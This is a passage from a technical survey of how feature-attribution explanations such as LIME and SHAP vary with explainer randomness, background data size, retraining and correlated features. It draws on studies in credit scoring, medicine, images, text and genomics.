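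Random variation between LIME runs can hide real effects. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment on 120 cases that grouped numerical features into bins and measured how much the explanations changed. With five or more bins, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two ordinary reruns, so someone comparing two single runs could not have detected the effect of the binning. In one setting with three bins, SHAP's explanations changed by about 5 percent of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking, though the top three stayed the same.

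### Explainers that make no random draws

TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact Shapley values for models built from them. It returns the same values every time if the background is fixed. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients also give repeatable results. Users' choices can still change the results, such as the background for TreeSHAP, or the baseline and number of integration steps for Integrated Gradients.

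Software defaults can also change an explanation. Since version 0.47.0, Kernel SHAP in the SHAP package keeps ten features by default and sets the attributions of the rest to zero. Earlier versions used a statistical criterion to choose how many features to keep if they had evaluated less than a fifth of the possible coalitions, and otherwise kept them all. A hospital whose model uses 20 features could therefore get a different explanation for the same patient after a routine update, even with the same model and seed.

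An explainer without randomness can also pass on uncertainty from the model. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) considers the probabilities in a tree's leaves, the end points where the tree makes its predictions. If 3 of the 10 training patients in a leaf died, the tree predicts a risk of 30 percent. One more patient with an unknown outcome would change this to between 27 and 36 percent. The method carries such ranges through to the SHAP values, which become intervals even though TreeSHAP would return the same values on every run.

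### How many background cases a ranking needs

A linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i$, shows how much error the background draw causes. Adding feature $i$ to a coalition replaces the background average $\bar z_i$ with the patient's value $x_i$. The attribution is therefore

$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\bar z_i).$$

Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, prove a more general formula for models with curvature, which reduces to this one when the model is linear. The change is the same for every coalition, so sampling coalitions adds no error. Only $\bar z_i$ varies between runs. It is an average over $K$ random patients, which gives the attribution a standard error of

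$$\mathrm{SE}(\phi_i)=\frac{|w_i|\,\sigma_i}{\sqrt K},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the feature's standard deviation. If the weight and the standard deviation are both 1, the error is $1/\sqrt K$, or 0.1 with the customary 100 background cases.

A ranking depends on the difference between two attributions. If the two features are independent, their variances add, and the error of the difference is $\sqrt{2/K}$, or 0.14 with 100 cases. Reducing it to 0.025 requires

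$$K=\frac{2}{0.025^2}=3{,}200.$$

If the true attributions of age and blood pressure differ by 0.05, a run with 100 background cases ranks them in the wrong order 36 percent of the time, and two such runs rank them differently 46 percent of the time. With 3,200 cases, these figures fall to 2 and 4 percent. If the attributions differed by 0.5, 100 cases would be enough to rank them reliably, so no single background size suits every explanation.

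When the $K$ background cases are drawn without replacement from a training set of $N$ patients, the error is multiplied by a further factor of about $\sqrt{1-K/N}$. It disappears when the background includes the whole training set.

Sampling coalitions also adds error when the model has interactions. In the earlier alarm example, a fast pulse contributes 1 if low blood pressure is already present and 0 otherwise. Averaging over $M$ random orders estimates its Shapley value of ½ with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt M$, which is 0.05 for 100 orders.

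In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a version of SHAP for neural networks to explain a network that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients. They drew 100 new backgrounds at each of several sizes. If the variance were proportional to $1/K$, increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 cases would cut it tenfold. It fell about 14-fold for age, 5-fold for heart rate and 23-fold for sodium, so the rule gives the right order of magnitude for a real network.

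Yuan and colleagues ranked features by their importance summed over all 13,476 patients they explained. The rankings still changed between background draws because all the explanations in a run shared one background. With a background of 100 cases, the second quarter of the ranking was the least stable, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.79, against 0.90 for the top quarter and 0.95 for the bottom quarter. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important features more reliably than those in between. Their measure exaggerates the contrast, because features can leave a middle quarter by moving up or down but can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction.

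Computing time grows in proportion to the background, so 3,200 cases take 32 times as long as 100. Warnings and documentation in the available software encourage small backgrounds. In InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations*, an example with 455 cases produces a warning about slow run times, with a suggestion to sample or summarize the cases. For larger problems, the Kernel SHAP documentation recommends a single reference value or a summary by K-means clustering. But the SHAP package also offers SamplingExplainer for people who want a large background.

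### Explanation multiplicity in four datasets

Hwang and colleagues measured how often such errors change what a reader would see. They varied the explainer's seed with the trained model fixed, and separately varied the training seed with the explainer's seed fixed. Five seeds gave ten pairs of runs for each person.

They used two sets of loan data (German Credit and Give Me Some Credit), a medical dataset on diabetes and a census dataset on income. On each they trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (which builds many small trees in sequence), a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a larger neural network for tabular data. The main experiments used Kernel SHAP with 100 background cases. FT-Transformer had the highest rates of disagreement when only the explainer's seed changed:

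| Dataset | Cases | Features | Run pairs with a different top three | Usually the larger source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | Retraining |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | Retraining |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | Explainer |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | Explainer |

The percentages in the table are the shares above the top-3 reference from the Mallows model. The shares above the Euclidean reference all rounded to zero. The top-3 reference is lower than the smallest possible distance between two different sets of three features, so any change in membership exceeds it. A swap between third and fourth place, which many readers would ignore, therefore counts as much as replacing all three.

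On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed in 42.9 percent of run pairs, and the five runs did not all agree on it for 67.7 percent of applicants. Many applicants would therefore have been given a different main reason depending on the run. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions in this dataset are small and close together, so slight errors change their order. The leading feature differed in only 4.4 percent of pairs on German Credit and 5.9 percent on Diabetes, so most of the disagreement on these two smaller datasets was further down the ranking.

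Using more background cases reduced the disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49 percent at 100 cases to 19 percent at 1,600. On Diabetes, it fell to almost zero when the background was the whole training set of 313 people. On German Credit, it was still roughly 9 to 13 percent for the two neural networks with the full training set as background. The background was no longer sampled in that case, so the remaining disagreement must come from the sampling of coalitions, of which the program evaluated 1,024 out of 65,536.

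Explanations are also harder to reproduce when a model has many features. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, limiting each explanation to ten, the current default. Two runs shared about half of their ten features, and the top feature differed in 34 to 38 percent of pairs of runs.

Explanations generally varied more when the predicted probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 than when it was below 0.1 or above 0.9, although several types of model showed the opposite pattern on Give Me Some Credit. Explanations of confident predictions could still vary widely. One applicant in German Credit had a predicted probability of 0.94 of being a bad risk, but no two of the five runs gave the same top three features. The number of existing credits ranked second in one run and eleventh in another, with attributions between 0.004 and 0.084. This was an extreme case. For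 the median applicant in that dataset, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Retraining usually caused more disagreement than the explainer on the two small datasets and less on the two large ones, though some models were exceptions. This may be because more training data makes retrained models more alike, while a background of 100 cases is equally noisy however many records the hospital has. With only four datasets, which also differ in subject and class balance, the comparison can't establish that size is the cause.

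Five seeds also give only a small sample of the explanations one person could receive. If a different feature ranks first in one run out of ten, five runs will miss it 59 percent of the time. The incomplete control over SHAP's internal sampling, mentioned earlier, matters mainly on German Credit and the heart-rhythm data. On the other three datasets the budget covered every coalition, so the disagreement comes from the background.

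### Why K-means backgrounds repeat well

K-means clustering divides the training cases into groups and replaces each group with a typical case near its centre. Different seeds lead to similar centres, so the explanations hardly change between runs. Hwang and colleagues found that these explanations were stable but often far from those computed with the full training set.

Averaging the patients before querying the model can give a different attribution from averaging the model's predictions for them. Suppose a model's risk score is the square of the difference between a patient's temperature and 37 °C. Half the ordinary patients are at 36 °C and half at 38 °C, so each scores 1. A patient at 39 °C scores 4, so temperature contributes 4 − 1 = 3 compared with the ordinary patients. If a summary replaces the ordinary patients with a single centre at 37 °C, the comparison score is 0 and temperature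 contributes 4. Every rerun with this summary gives 4, but the comparison is with a patient at 37 °C, and the data contain no such patient.

The problem disappears for a linear model, because only the background's average enters the attribution, and centres weighted by the size of their groups have the same average as the data. For curved models, using more centres reduces the difference, but with 100 centres it was still large on Give Me Some Credit. For the decision tree, 89 percent of the K-means explanations had a different top three features from the full-background explanation, compared with 6 percent for random backgrounds of the same size. The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison because some of the neural networks' outputs differed slightly between the runs that Hwang and colleagues compared.

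A K-means explanation can correctly describe how an applicant differs from the 100 typical profiles it uses. But a lender who tells applicants that it compared them with the other applicants is describing the full background, which K-means only approximates. Hwang and colleagues also tried Compress Then Explain, which selects cases that together resemble the whole dataset. Its explanations stayed much closer to those from the full background, with 16 percent of the top threes differing for the decision tree, but it was about as repeatable as random sampling.

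### Early evidence from image explainers

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) was an early systematic study of explainer settings. It examined explanations of how four image classifiers labelled 1,735 photographs, all of which every classifier had labelled correctly. Two of the classifiers were standard networks of the time, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and the other two were versions trained to resist small changes to pixels.

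For images, LIME hides random groups of neighbouring pixels and records how the prediction changes. When Bansal and colleagues changed only LIME's random seed, the heatmaps for the standard networks had average structural similarities of 0.59 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. The pixel groups stayed the same between runs, so the heatmaps differed in the importance LIME assigned to each group.

Other settings had larger effects than the seed, and fixing the seed would not have removed them. Changing the number of pixel groups altered one measure of LIME's average accuracy 130 times as much as changing the seed did. Another method, occlusion, slides a grey square over the image. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, it gave a blank map when the square was 29 pixels or smaller, because covering so little of the ball barely affected the prediction.

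Plain gradients have no such settings, but their heatmaps look noisy. SmoothGrad produces cleaner heatmaps by averaging the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, but this requires choosing the number of copies and the noise level. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of copies, the heatmaps of a standard network grew more similar to the plain gradients of a different model, the network's attack-resistant counterpart. Smoothing can therefore make explanations look more alike without making them more faithful.

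The classifiers and software are old, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current systems. The study also showed that the average accuracy of explanations over the whole dataset barely changed even when there were large changes for individual images, so a benchmark that reports only averages would still not reveal them.

### Reducing the error and reporting it

A hospital with a small dataset and few features can avoid sampling. On Diabetes, using all 256 coalitions and all 313 training cases requires 80,128 predictions per person. Doing the same on Give Me Some Credit would require about 37 million (1,024 × 36,000), so most lenders would have to sample.

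Larger samples reduce the error predictably. Covert and Lee compared 250 runs of Kernel SHAP with the true values for one prediction and found that almost all the error was random variation rather than bias. The variance falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ coalitions, and *Shapley Values* (2025) reports that the standard formula for the error was already accurate at 256 coalitions in its example.

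Better sampling is cheaper than more sampling. Covert and Lee pair every coalition with its complement, the set of all the features it leaves out. Across four datasets, Kernel SHAP then needed on average about a ninth as many samples for the same accuracy. Goldwasser and Hooker add a simpler approximation of the model, whose Shapley values a formula gives exactly. They estimate both sets of values from the same coalitions and use the known error of the approximation to correct the estimate for the real model:

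$$\tilde\phi_i=\hat\phi_i-c\,\big(\hat\phi_i^{\text{approx}}-\phi_i^{\text{approx}}\big).$$

With the best choice of $c$, the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ of its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two estimates. The reduction is small when the approximation is poor. A correlation of 0.95 removes 90 percent of the variance, which is about the largest reduction observed.

Covert and Lee also provide error bars. While the main run continues, they compute several independent estimates from small batches of $m$ coalitions, then scale the variance of these estimates by $m/n$ to get 95 percent intervals for the final attributions. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below 1 percent of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. For example, if the largest standard error is 0.004 after 1,000 coalitions and the attributions range from −0.02 to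 0.10, the error is 3.3 percent of the gap, and the run needs about eleven times as many coalitions to reach 1 percent. Even then, two features whose attributions differ by less than the remaining error could still swap ranks.

These intervals measure the error from sampling coalitions for a fixed background. On Give Me Some Credit, where the program evaluated every coalition, they would have had zero width even though the leading feature changed in 42.9 percent of run pairs. The hospital can include the variation from the background by drawing a new one for each batch. Ten runs with 100 different background cases each take about as much computation as one run with 1,000. If each run evaluates every coalition, the average of the ten explanations is exactly the explanation for the pooled 1,000 cases, and the spread between the runs shows how uncertain that average is.

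Readers who use only the ranking of features need a test of that ranking. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) offers tests for SHAP and LIME that show how many of the top ranks can be confirmed at a chosen error rate. At 5 percent, the tests failed to confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs, and in the best case they confirmed the top six. A hospital could show doctors only the features whose ranks are confirmed. Hwang and colleagues note that a Bayesian method by Slack and colleagues also gives intervals for attributions, but that its evaluation did not cover disagreement in rankings. For global importance, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) derives confidence intervals for the average absolute and average squared SHAP value.

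So that an auditor can repeat a Kernel SHAP run, the hospital should store the seed, the background cases themselves, the number of coalitions, the rule for keeping features, the software version and the attributions it showed to the doctor.

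## Variation from training the model again

A hospital can reduce explainer variation by using more background cases or more coalitions, but neither reduces training variation, which affects even exact explainers.

### How training runs drift apart

Training a neural network reduces its loss, a measure of error. The loss has many low regions, and the random starting weights influence which one training reaches. Networks with different weights can still compute the same function, though. If two hidden units swap places along with all their connections, the network gives the same output for every input, and SHAP or Integrated Gradients will explain it the same way.

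The order of the data matters because networks usually learn from a small batch of examples at a time. For example, suppose a model consists of a single number, the estimated risk of death. It starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards each patient's outcome, which is 1 for death and 0 for survival. If the first patient dies and the second survives, the estimate goes to 0.75 and then 0.375. In the opposite order, it goes to 0.25 and then 0.625. Smaller steps reduce this difference, and can nearly eliminate it if the loss has only one low point. In a neural network, an early difference can lead two runs towards different low regions of the loss, and smaller steps later won't bring them back together.

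Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Runs with different seeds switch off different units, so they adjust the weights differently.

Graphics processors (GPUs) can introduce randomness that setting a seed does not control. Computers round the result of every floating-point addition, so the order of a sum can change its value. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding removes the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU divides a long sum among many parallel threads, and some operations add the partial results in whatever order the threads finish. The differences usually affect only the last digits, but they can grow during training because each step builds on the previous one.

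### Why equal accuracy doesn't settle the attributions

Two models can be equally accurate but score patients differently, because accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each score falls. Suppose two models give points for old age, low blood pressure and a fast pulse, and raise an alarm above 3.5 points. Model A gives 3, 2 and 2 points, and model B gives 2, 2 and 3. Both raise the alarm for exactly the patients who have at least two signs, so their accuracy is the same on any dataset. A patient with all three signs gets 7 points from both. But when that score is explained relative to a patient with no signs, age contributes most in model A and pulse contributes most in model B.

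The two models' attributions can disagree even when the signs are uncorrelated. The disagreement disappears if the explainer is applied to the alarm itself, because both models then compute the same function and each sign gets a third of the attribution. Researchers usually explain a score or a probability instead.

The models that perform about equally well on a learning task form its Rashomon set. How far apart they can be depends on how steeply the loss rises around its minimum. If a weight ends up a distance $\delta$ from its best value, the loss is approximately

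$$L(\delta)\approx L_{\min}+\tfrac12\lambda\delta^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss. Accepting any model whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore allows

$$|\delta|\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\lambda=2$, the weight can move by 0.1. If the loss is flatter, with $\lambda=0.02$, the weight can move by 1. Correlated features are a common reason for the loss to be this flat. In a linear model, the attribution $w_i(x_i-\bar z_i)$ changes in proportion to the weight, so a tiny increase in loss can accompany a large change in the explanation. Making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller narrows the weight's range only tenfold.

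Brunet and colleagues (2022) studied this problem, which they called model indeterminacy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites their work for the point that disagreement between explanations is decoupled from disagreement between predictions. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) also cites their work as evidence that models with nearly identical performance can give conflicting explanations of the same decision. Checking that a retrained model makes the same predictions as the old one is therefore no substitute for comparing their explanations.

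### Making training deterministic

Leventi-Peetz and Östreich tried to remove all randomness from training. They trained a small network on 2,000 photographs to tell cats from dogs. They fixed the seeds of three random number generators, set separate seeds for dropout and for the random flips, rotations and zooms of the training images, and configured the software to use deterministic operations. Every training run on a given machine then produced the same weights and the same explanations from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the regions of an image that support a particular class.

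Running the same code with the same seeds on another machine produced a different network. Accuracy was 84.9 percent on a machine with a graphics card and 83.6 percent on one without. The network trained with the graphics card correctly classified a photograph of a chow as a dog with 88 percent confidence, while the other classified it as a cat with 76 percent. The heatmaps also differed, though partly because they explained different predictions. The few first-layer weights that Leventi-Peetz and Östreich list have the same signs and roughly similar sizes on both machines, as expected when training starts from the same weights, but those near the output are not similar.

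A small version of Xception, a well-known image classifier, was harder to train deterministically. Training was deterministic on ordinary processors, but to make it so on a graphics card, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich had to replace one type of layer and remove the connections that skip over layers. The new network had little in common with the original. Deterministic training on an ordinary processor was also slower, taking about 52 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 18 seconds for nondeterministic training on a graphics card.

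Deterministic training is useful for experiments because a researcher who changes only the seed knows that any change in the explanation comes from the seed. But as with a published seed, a hundred identical reruns contain no more information about training variation than one. In this experiment, changing the hardware had an effect like changing the random seed, and a single change of machine was enough to change a prediction from dog to cat.

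### Chest X-rays and handwritten digits

Watson and colleagues measured how much explanations changed between training runs for several kinds of model. Their chest X-ray experiments used a pre-trained DenseNet-121 network and 77,483 images, 47 percent of which were labelled as showing fluid in the lungs. They also trained a range of models to recognize handwritten digits. Between runs they changed the random seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate. The dropout rate is a design choice rather than a random one, but changing it had much the same effect as changing the seed.

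Their consistency score is based on how easily a classifier can tell two models' explanations apart. They explained the test images with both models, using SHAP or Integrated Gradients, then trained a logistic regression to identify which model each attribution came from. If $M_{ab}$ is the accuracy of this classifier for models $a$ and $b$, the score is

$$C=1-\frac1\alpha\sum_{(a,b)}2\,\big|M_{ab}-0.5\big|,$$

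where $\alpha$ is the number of pairs. A classifier that can only guess has an accuracy of 0.5, which gives $C=1$. One that is always right gives $C=0$.

| Model | Images | Explainer | Average accuracy | Consistency $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | SHAP | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | Digits | SHAP | 99.1% | 0.22 |
| Simple fully connected network | Digits | SHAP | 98.1% | 0.07 |
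| Two-layer convolutional network | Digits | SHAP | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| Two-layer convolutional network | Digits | Integrated Gradients | 99.0% | 0 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | SHAP | 99.4% | 0 |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | SHAP | 75.7% | 0.33 |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 75.7% | 0.17 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNets | X-rays | SHAP | 80.8% | 0.34 |

The score of 0.33 means that the classifier identified the right X-ray model about 83 percent of the time. Some differences between SHAP heatmaps were in the lungs and heart, and others were in the background, which should not affect the diagnosis.

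The Integrated Gradients results are the strongest evidence that training caused the variation, because this method involves no random sampling. Watson and colleagues also compared the layers of pairs of digit networks trained with different seeds. The final layers were very similar but the middle layers differed considerably, which would explain how the networks could reach the same answers in different ways.

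The score shows that a difference is detectable, which is not the same as showing that it is large. Suppose retraining raises the attribution of every pixel by the same small amount, one-tenth of its standard deviation across images. The ranking of the pixels doesn't change in any image. But a digit image has 784 pixels, and if they vary independently and normally, the best classifier can combine these small shifts to reach an accuracy of

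$$M=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12\times0.1\times\sqrt{784}\right)=\Phi(1.4)\approx0.92,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives $C\approx0.16$, although any reader would consider the explanations the same. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, $C$ would be practically 0. Real pixels are correlated with their neighbours, so the exact numbers would be different, but a high-dimensional explanation gives a classifier many small clues to add up.

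The score can also miss a total disagreement. Suppose that under model A, age is the leading factor for half the patients and blood pressure for the other half, and that under model B the halves are swapped. No patient has the same leading factor under both models. But the classifier receives only the attribution, not the patient's identity, and age and blood pressure lead equally often under both models. It therefore can't do better than chance, and $C$ is 1.

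Watson and colleagues rejected cosine similarity because they thought it would miss small but important changes. They describe $M$ as the average training accuracy from tenfold cross-validation. If this means accuracy on the same examples that the classifier learned from, overfitting would lower $C$ further. The low scores show that retraining changes the explanations in ways the classifier can detect, but one would need to compare the highlighted regions to know how often a radiologist would look somewhere else.

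The high consistency of the support vector machines follows from the mathematics of their training and is no evidence that they found the features that really distinguish the digits. They find a boundary between classes by minimizing a bowl-shaped function with a single lowest point. If the data and settings stay the same, a new seed or a different order can't change where a completed training run ends, so the consistency should in fact have been close to 1. The machines' accuracy also varied slightly between runs, so something else must have changed, perhaps the point at which the program stopped searching.

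The support vector machines were less accurate than most of the networks, so a user who chose them for their consistent explanations would get more errors. The single minimum of their training objective depends on the training data, so a new sample of patients could still change the explanation.

### Text classifiers

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, found similar variation in networks that classify text. They used seven datasets, including film reviews, tweets and hospital notes, and trained each network with ten seeds. They then used gradients, LIME and attention (the weights with which a network combines the words of a text) to identify the words most important to each network. On average, 40 to 60 percent of these words differed between seeds.

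Their comparisons used the top 20 percent of words in each text and the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap. Two random selections of this size would have a distance of about 89 percent, so the networks agreed much more than chance. If the 40 to 60 percent refers to this distance, the disagreement is also milder than it sounds, because two lists at a distance of 50 percent share two-thirds of their words. The LIME results include variation from the explainer, because each explanation used a new random sample. Attention and gradients don't have this variation, but they showed the same pattern. Attention patterns were just as unstable when Madhyastha and Jain used 100 seeds on three of the datasets.

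Some of this variation comes from the path that training takes. Madhyastha and Jain kept a running average of the weights, updated after every batch, and started each new pass through the data from that average. This reduced the standard deviation of accuracy by 72 percent on average, and in one comparison it reduced the difference between attention patterns by about 60 percent. However, one type of network dropped from 87.4 to 85.9 percent accuracy on notes from diabetes patients.

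Accuracy differed between seeds in these experiments, with a standard deviation of up to 2.65 points, so some of the disagreement could come from comparing better models with worse ones. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, addressed this by selecting models of similar quality. To distinguish news articles from opinion pieces, they trained 200 versions of CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million weights. They kept the 100 most accurate, which scored between 95.4 and 96.6 percent on the test articles. The difference between the best and worst of these was not statistically significant.

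Bogaert and colleagues then chose two short news texts that the models classified the same way, and explained them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the words. The correlation between explanations from different seeds was 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other, where 1 would mean identical explanations and 0 unrelated ones. Choosing better models hardly helped:

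| Models compared | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 100 most accurate | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 50 most accurate | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The confidence intervals for these groups overlap, so even the slight increase may be due to chance.

Three models trained with different seeds all classified one article correctly. The explanations for two of them emphasized conjunctions and punctuation, including quotation marks, while the explanation for the third emphasized nouns such as "parties", "government" and "the European Union". A reader would conclude from the first two explanations that the model recognizes the style of news writing, and from the third that it recognizes political subjects.

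The correlations come from only two texts of about 50 words each, one language model and one explainer, and they differ too much between the texts to be a good guide to a typical article. The models are also only approximately equal, since, as Bogaert and colleagues point out, a larger test set would detect smaller differences in accuracy. On the other hand, all 200 versions started from the same pre-trained language model, and the seed affected only the final stage of training. Repeating the pre-training as well would probably have made the explanations more varied.

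For comparison, a logistic regression was trained on 19 features of the writing, such as the proportion of adjectives and the use of first-person pronouns. Its explanations were identical every time, but its accuracy was only 88.9 percent.

A follow-up by Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, shows that stability depends on how much of the network the seed can affect. They trained CamemBERT either in full or with its language layers frozen, so that only the final classification part could change. For a 51-word text, they kept the seven most important words from each of 100 explanations. The words kept for the frozen models included only 10 different words in all, while those for the fully trained models included most of the words in the text.

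### Molecules in infected cells

Biologists use attributions to decide which molecules to study further, so an unstable ranking can lead a laboratory to study the wrong ones. *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* (Claborne, Flores and colleagues, 2026) tested the stability of attributions in networks that distinguish human lung cells infected with influenza from uninfected cells. The networks used levels of proteins, lipids and metabolites as inputs, and a version of SHAP for neural networks computed the attributions. Each training step used all the training samples, so the order of the data had no effect, and the only random differences between runs were the initial weights and dropout.

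Some molecules that ranked among the most important in one run fell below the median in another. Others ranked near the bottom in most runs but occasionally near the top. A laboratory that trained the network only once could have mistaken one of these molecules for an important finding.

All of the networks classified the held-out samples perfectly, so accuracy didn't help in choosing between them. This isn't surprising with 60 samples and about 2,500 molecules. When there are more features than training samples, a simple linear rule can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, and many different rules will fit them equally well. The top-ranked molecules were still useful for prediction. Claborne and colleagues trained a random forest, a separate type of model, on only the top 10 percent of molecules from each network. On average, it ranked an infected sample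 above an uninfected one at least 98 percent of the time.

The networks might have relied on different molecules from the same biological pathways, in which case a biologist could still draw the same conclusion from each run. Claborne and colleagues tested this by identifying the biological functions most associated with each ranking. The top ten functions also tended to differ between runs, so substitution within pathways doesn't seem to explain the instability. However, small changes among closely ranked functions can alter any top-ten list, and could account for part of the difference.

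Irrelevant measurements made the rankings less stable. When Claborne and colleagues added random numbers to the data as if they were extra metabolites, the ranking of the real molecules moved away from the original. Enlarging the part of the network that handled metabolites and shrinking the part that handled proteins reduced this effect in smaller networks, but also made them less accurate. In larger networks, the rankings were more stable without the adjustment.

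### Whether explanations form clusters

Explanations from different training runs might vary around one typical explanation, or they might fall into a few groups of similar explanations. This affects how to report them, because an average could represent a single group fairly well but might not describe any of the models if there were two groups. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert left open which of these patterns applied to their text models.

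Bensmail's EvoXplain procedure collects attributions from many trained models and uses K-means to divide them into two to eight groups. For each division, it calculates a silhouette score, which compares how close each explanation is to its own group and to the nearest other group. The score is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. If no division reaches 0.15, the procedure reports a single group.

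In the main experiment, Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. There was one model for each combination of 100 training-test splits and 100 strengths of regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small. With LIME, the procedure found two groups in every split. With SHAP, applied to the same models, it found three groups in 56 splits, two in 19, and four or more in 25.

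A closer look showed that the explanations varied continuously rather than forming separate clusters. They shifted gradually as regularization became weaker, and even explanations from different groups had an average cosine similarity of 0.83. K-means divides data into groups even when the data is continuous. Points spread evenly along a line have a silhouette score of about 0.63 when split down the middle, so passing a threshold of 0.15 doesn't prove that the groups are separate. Bensmail therefore describes the result as a graded path and makes no claim about the number of clusters.

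Models at the strongly and weakly regularized ends of the path still led to different biological findings, although their accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points. Their average explanations shared about 34 of their top 50 genes. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly regularized models in 73 of the 100 divisions, and for weakly regularized models in none.

This kind of logistic regression, like a support vector machine, has a single best solution once the data and the strength of regularization are fixed. Its explanation can therefore be the same under every random seed and still change when an engineer chooses a slightly different setting.

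Bensmail also trained two other types of model on the same data with different seeds. The explanations of boosted trees were concentrated around one pattern. Most of the neural networks agreed with one another too, but a minority gave explanations with the signs reversed. These reversals may be less serious than they look. A network with two classes computes a score for each, $z_0$ and $z_1$, and the probability of class 1 depends only on the difference:

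$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_0)}}.$$

Suppose that two networks both give scores of $(0,0)$ for a reference case. For a patient, one gives $(-2,1)$ and the other gives $(-4,-1)$. The class 1 score is 3 higher than the other score in both networks, so both predict class 1 with a probability of 95 percent. But relative to the reference case, attributions of the class 1 score add up to 1 in the first network and −1 in the second. Bensmail's SHAP explanations used the class 1 score, and Bensmail notes that such explanations can differ in sign from explanations of the probability. Explaining the difference between the two scores would avoid this problem.

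### How much more data helps

More training data should make explanations more alike, because it rules out models that fitted a small sample well only by luck. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can We Agree?*, using SHAP on five public datasets. Explanations varied widely when the models had fewer than 128 training cases, and agreed more as the number of cases increased.

How many cases are enough depends on how much the data reveal about each weight. In linear regression, the standard error along a given direction is

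$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\lambda}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in the outcome, $n$ is the number of cases and $\lambda$ is again the curvature of the loss, which here depends on how much the patients vary in that direction. If $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, 100 cases give an error of 0.1. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the same precision takes 10,000 cases, and if $\lambda$ is 0, no amount of data is enough. A fixed threshold such as 128 cases therefore can't apply to every learning task.

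Genetic studies are especially vulnerable to this variation because they often have many features and few patients. Bensmail reconstructed a published method for finding biomarkers and repeated it on 20 resamples of the original patients. Averaging the explanations produced a list of 50 genes, but no model had more than 23 of them in its own top 50. None of the 50 genes appeared in the top 50 of all 20 models. The explanations still disagreed when the models were evaluated on the same patients, so the models themselves must have differed.

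More data won't help choose between models that perform equally well on the whole population. Models A and B in the alarm example raise the same alarms for every possible patient, so they would be as accurate as each other on a million records, just as on a hundred. A hospital can test for this problem by training several models with different seeds on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 of its patients, then checking how often the models at each size agree on the leading factor. If agreement is still rising at 4,000, collecting more records will probably help. If it has levelled off at 52 percent, the hospital will need another solution.

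## Why correlated features change places in the ranking

When two features carry the same information, more patients won't show which of them a model should use. The extreme case is a measurement that a hospital has recorded twice. Suppose $x_1=x_2$ for every patient and the correct prediction is simply that value. Then the model

$$f(x)=a\,x_1+(1-a)\,x_2$$

is perfectly accurate for every choice of $a$.

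Suppose a patient has $x_1=x_2=2$ and both columns average zero in the background data. Every version of the model predicts 2. The formula for linear models, $w_i(x_i-\bar z_i)$, gives attributions of (1.8, 0.2) at $a=0.9$ and (0.2, 1.8) at $a=0.1$. Both pairs add up to 2, and each is correct for its own model.

SHAP gives different attributions for the two models because it evaluates them on inputs that match no real patient. To measure what the first column contributes alone, it sets $x_1=2$ and takes $x_2$ from the background data. The first model then predicts 1.8 on average and the second 0.2. The two columns never differ in the hospital's records, so both models fit the training data equally well.

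### The shape of the Rashomon set

Real features are seldom exact copies. For linear models with squared error, the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid around the best-fitting weights, as Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) show in *Partial Order in Chaos*. With two features of mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, changing the best weights by $(u_1,u_2)$ adds

$$u_1^2+u_2^2+2\rho\,u_1u_2$$

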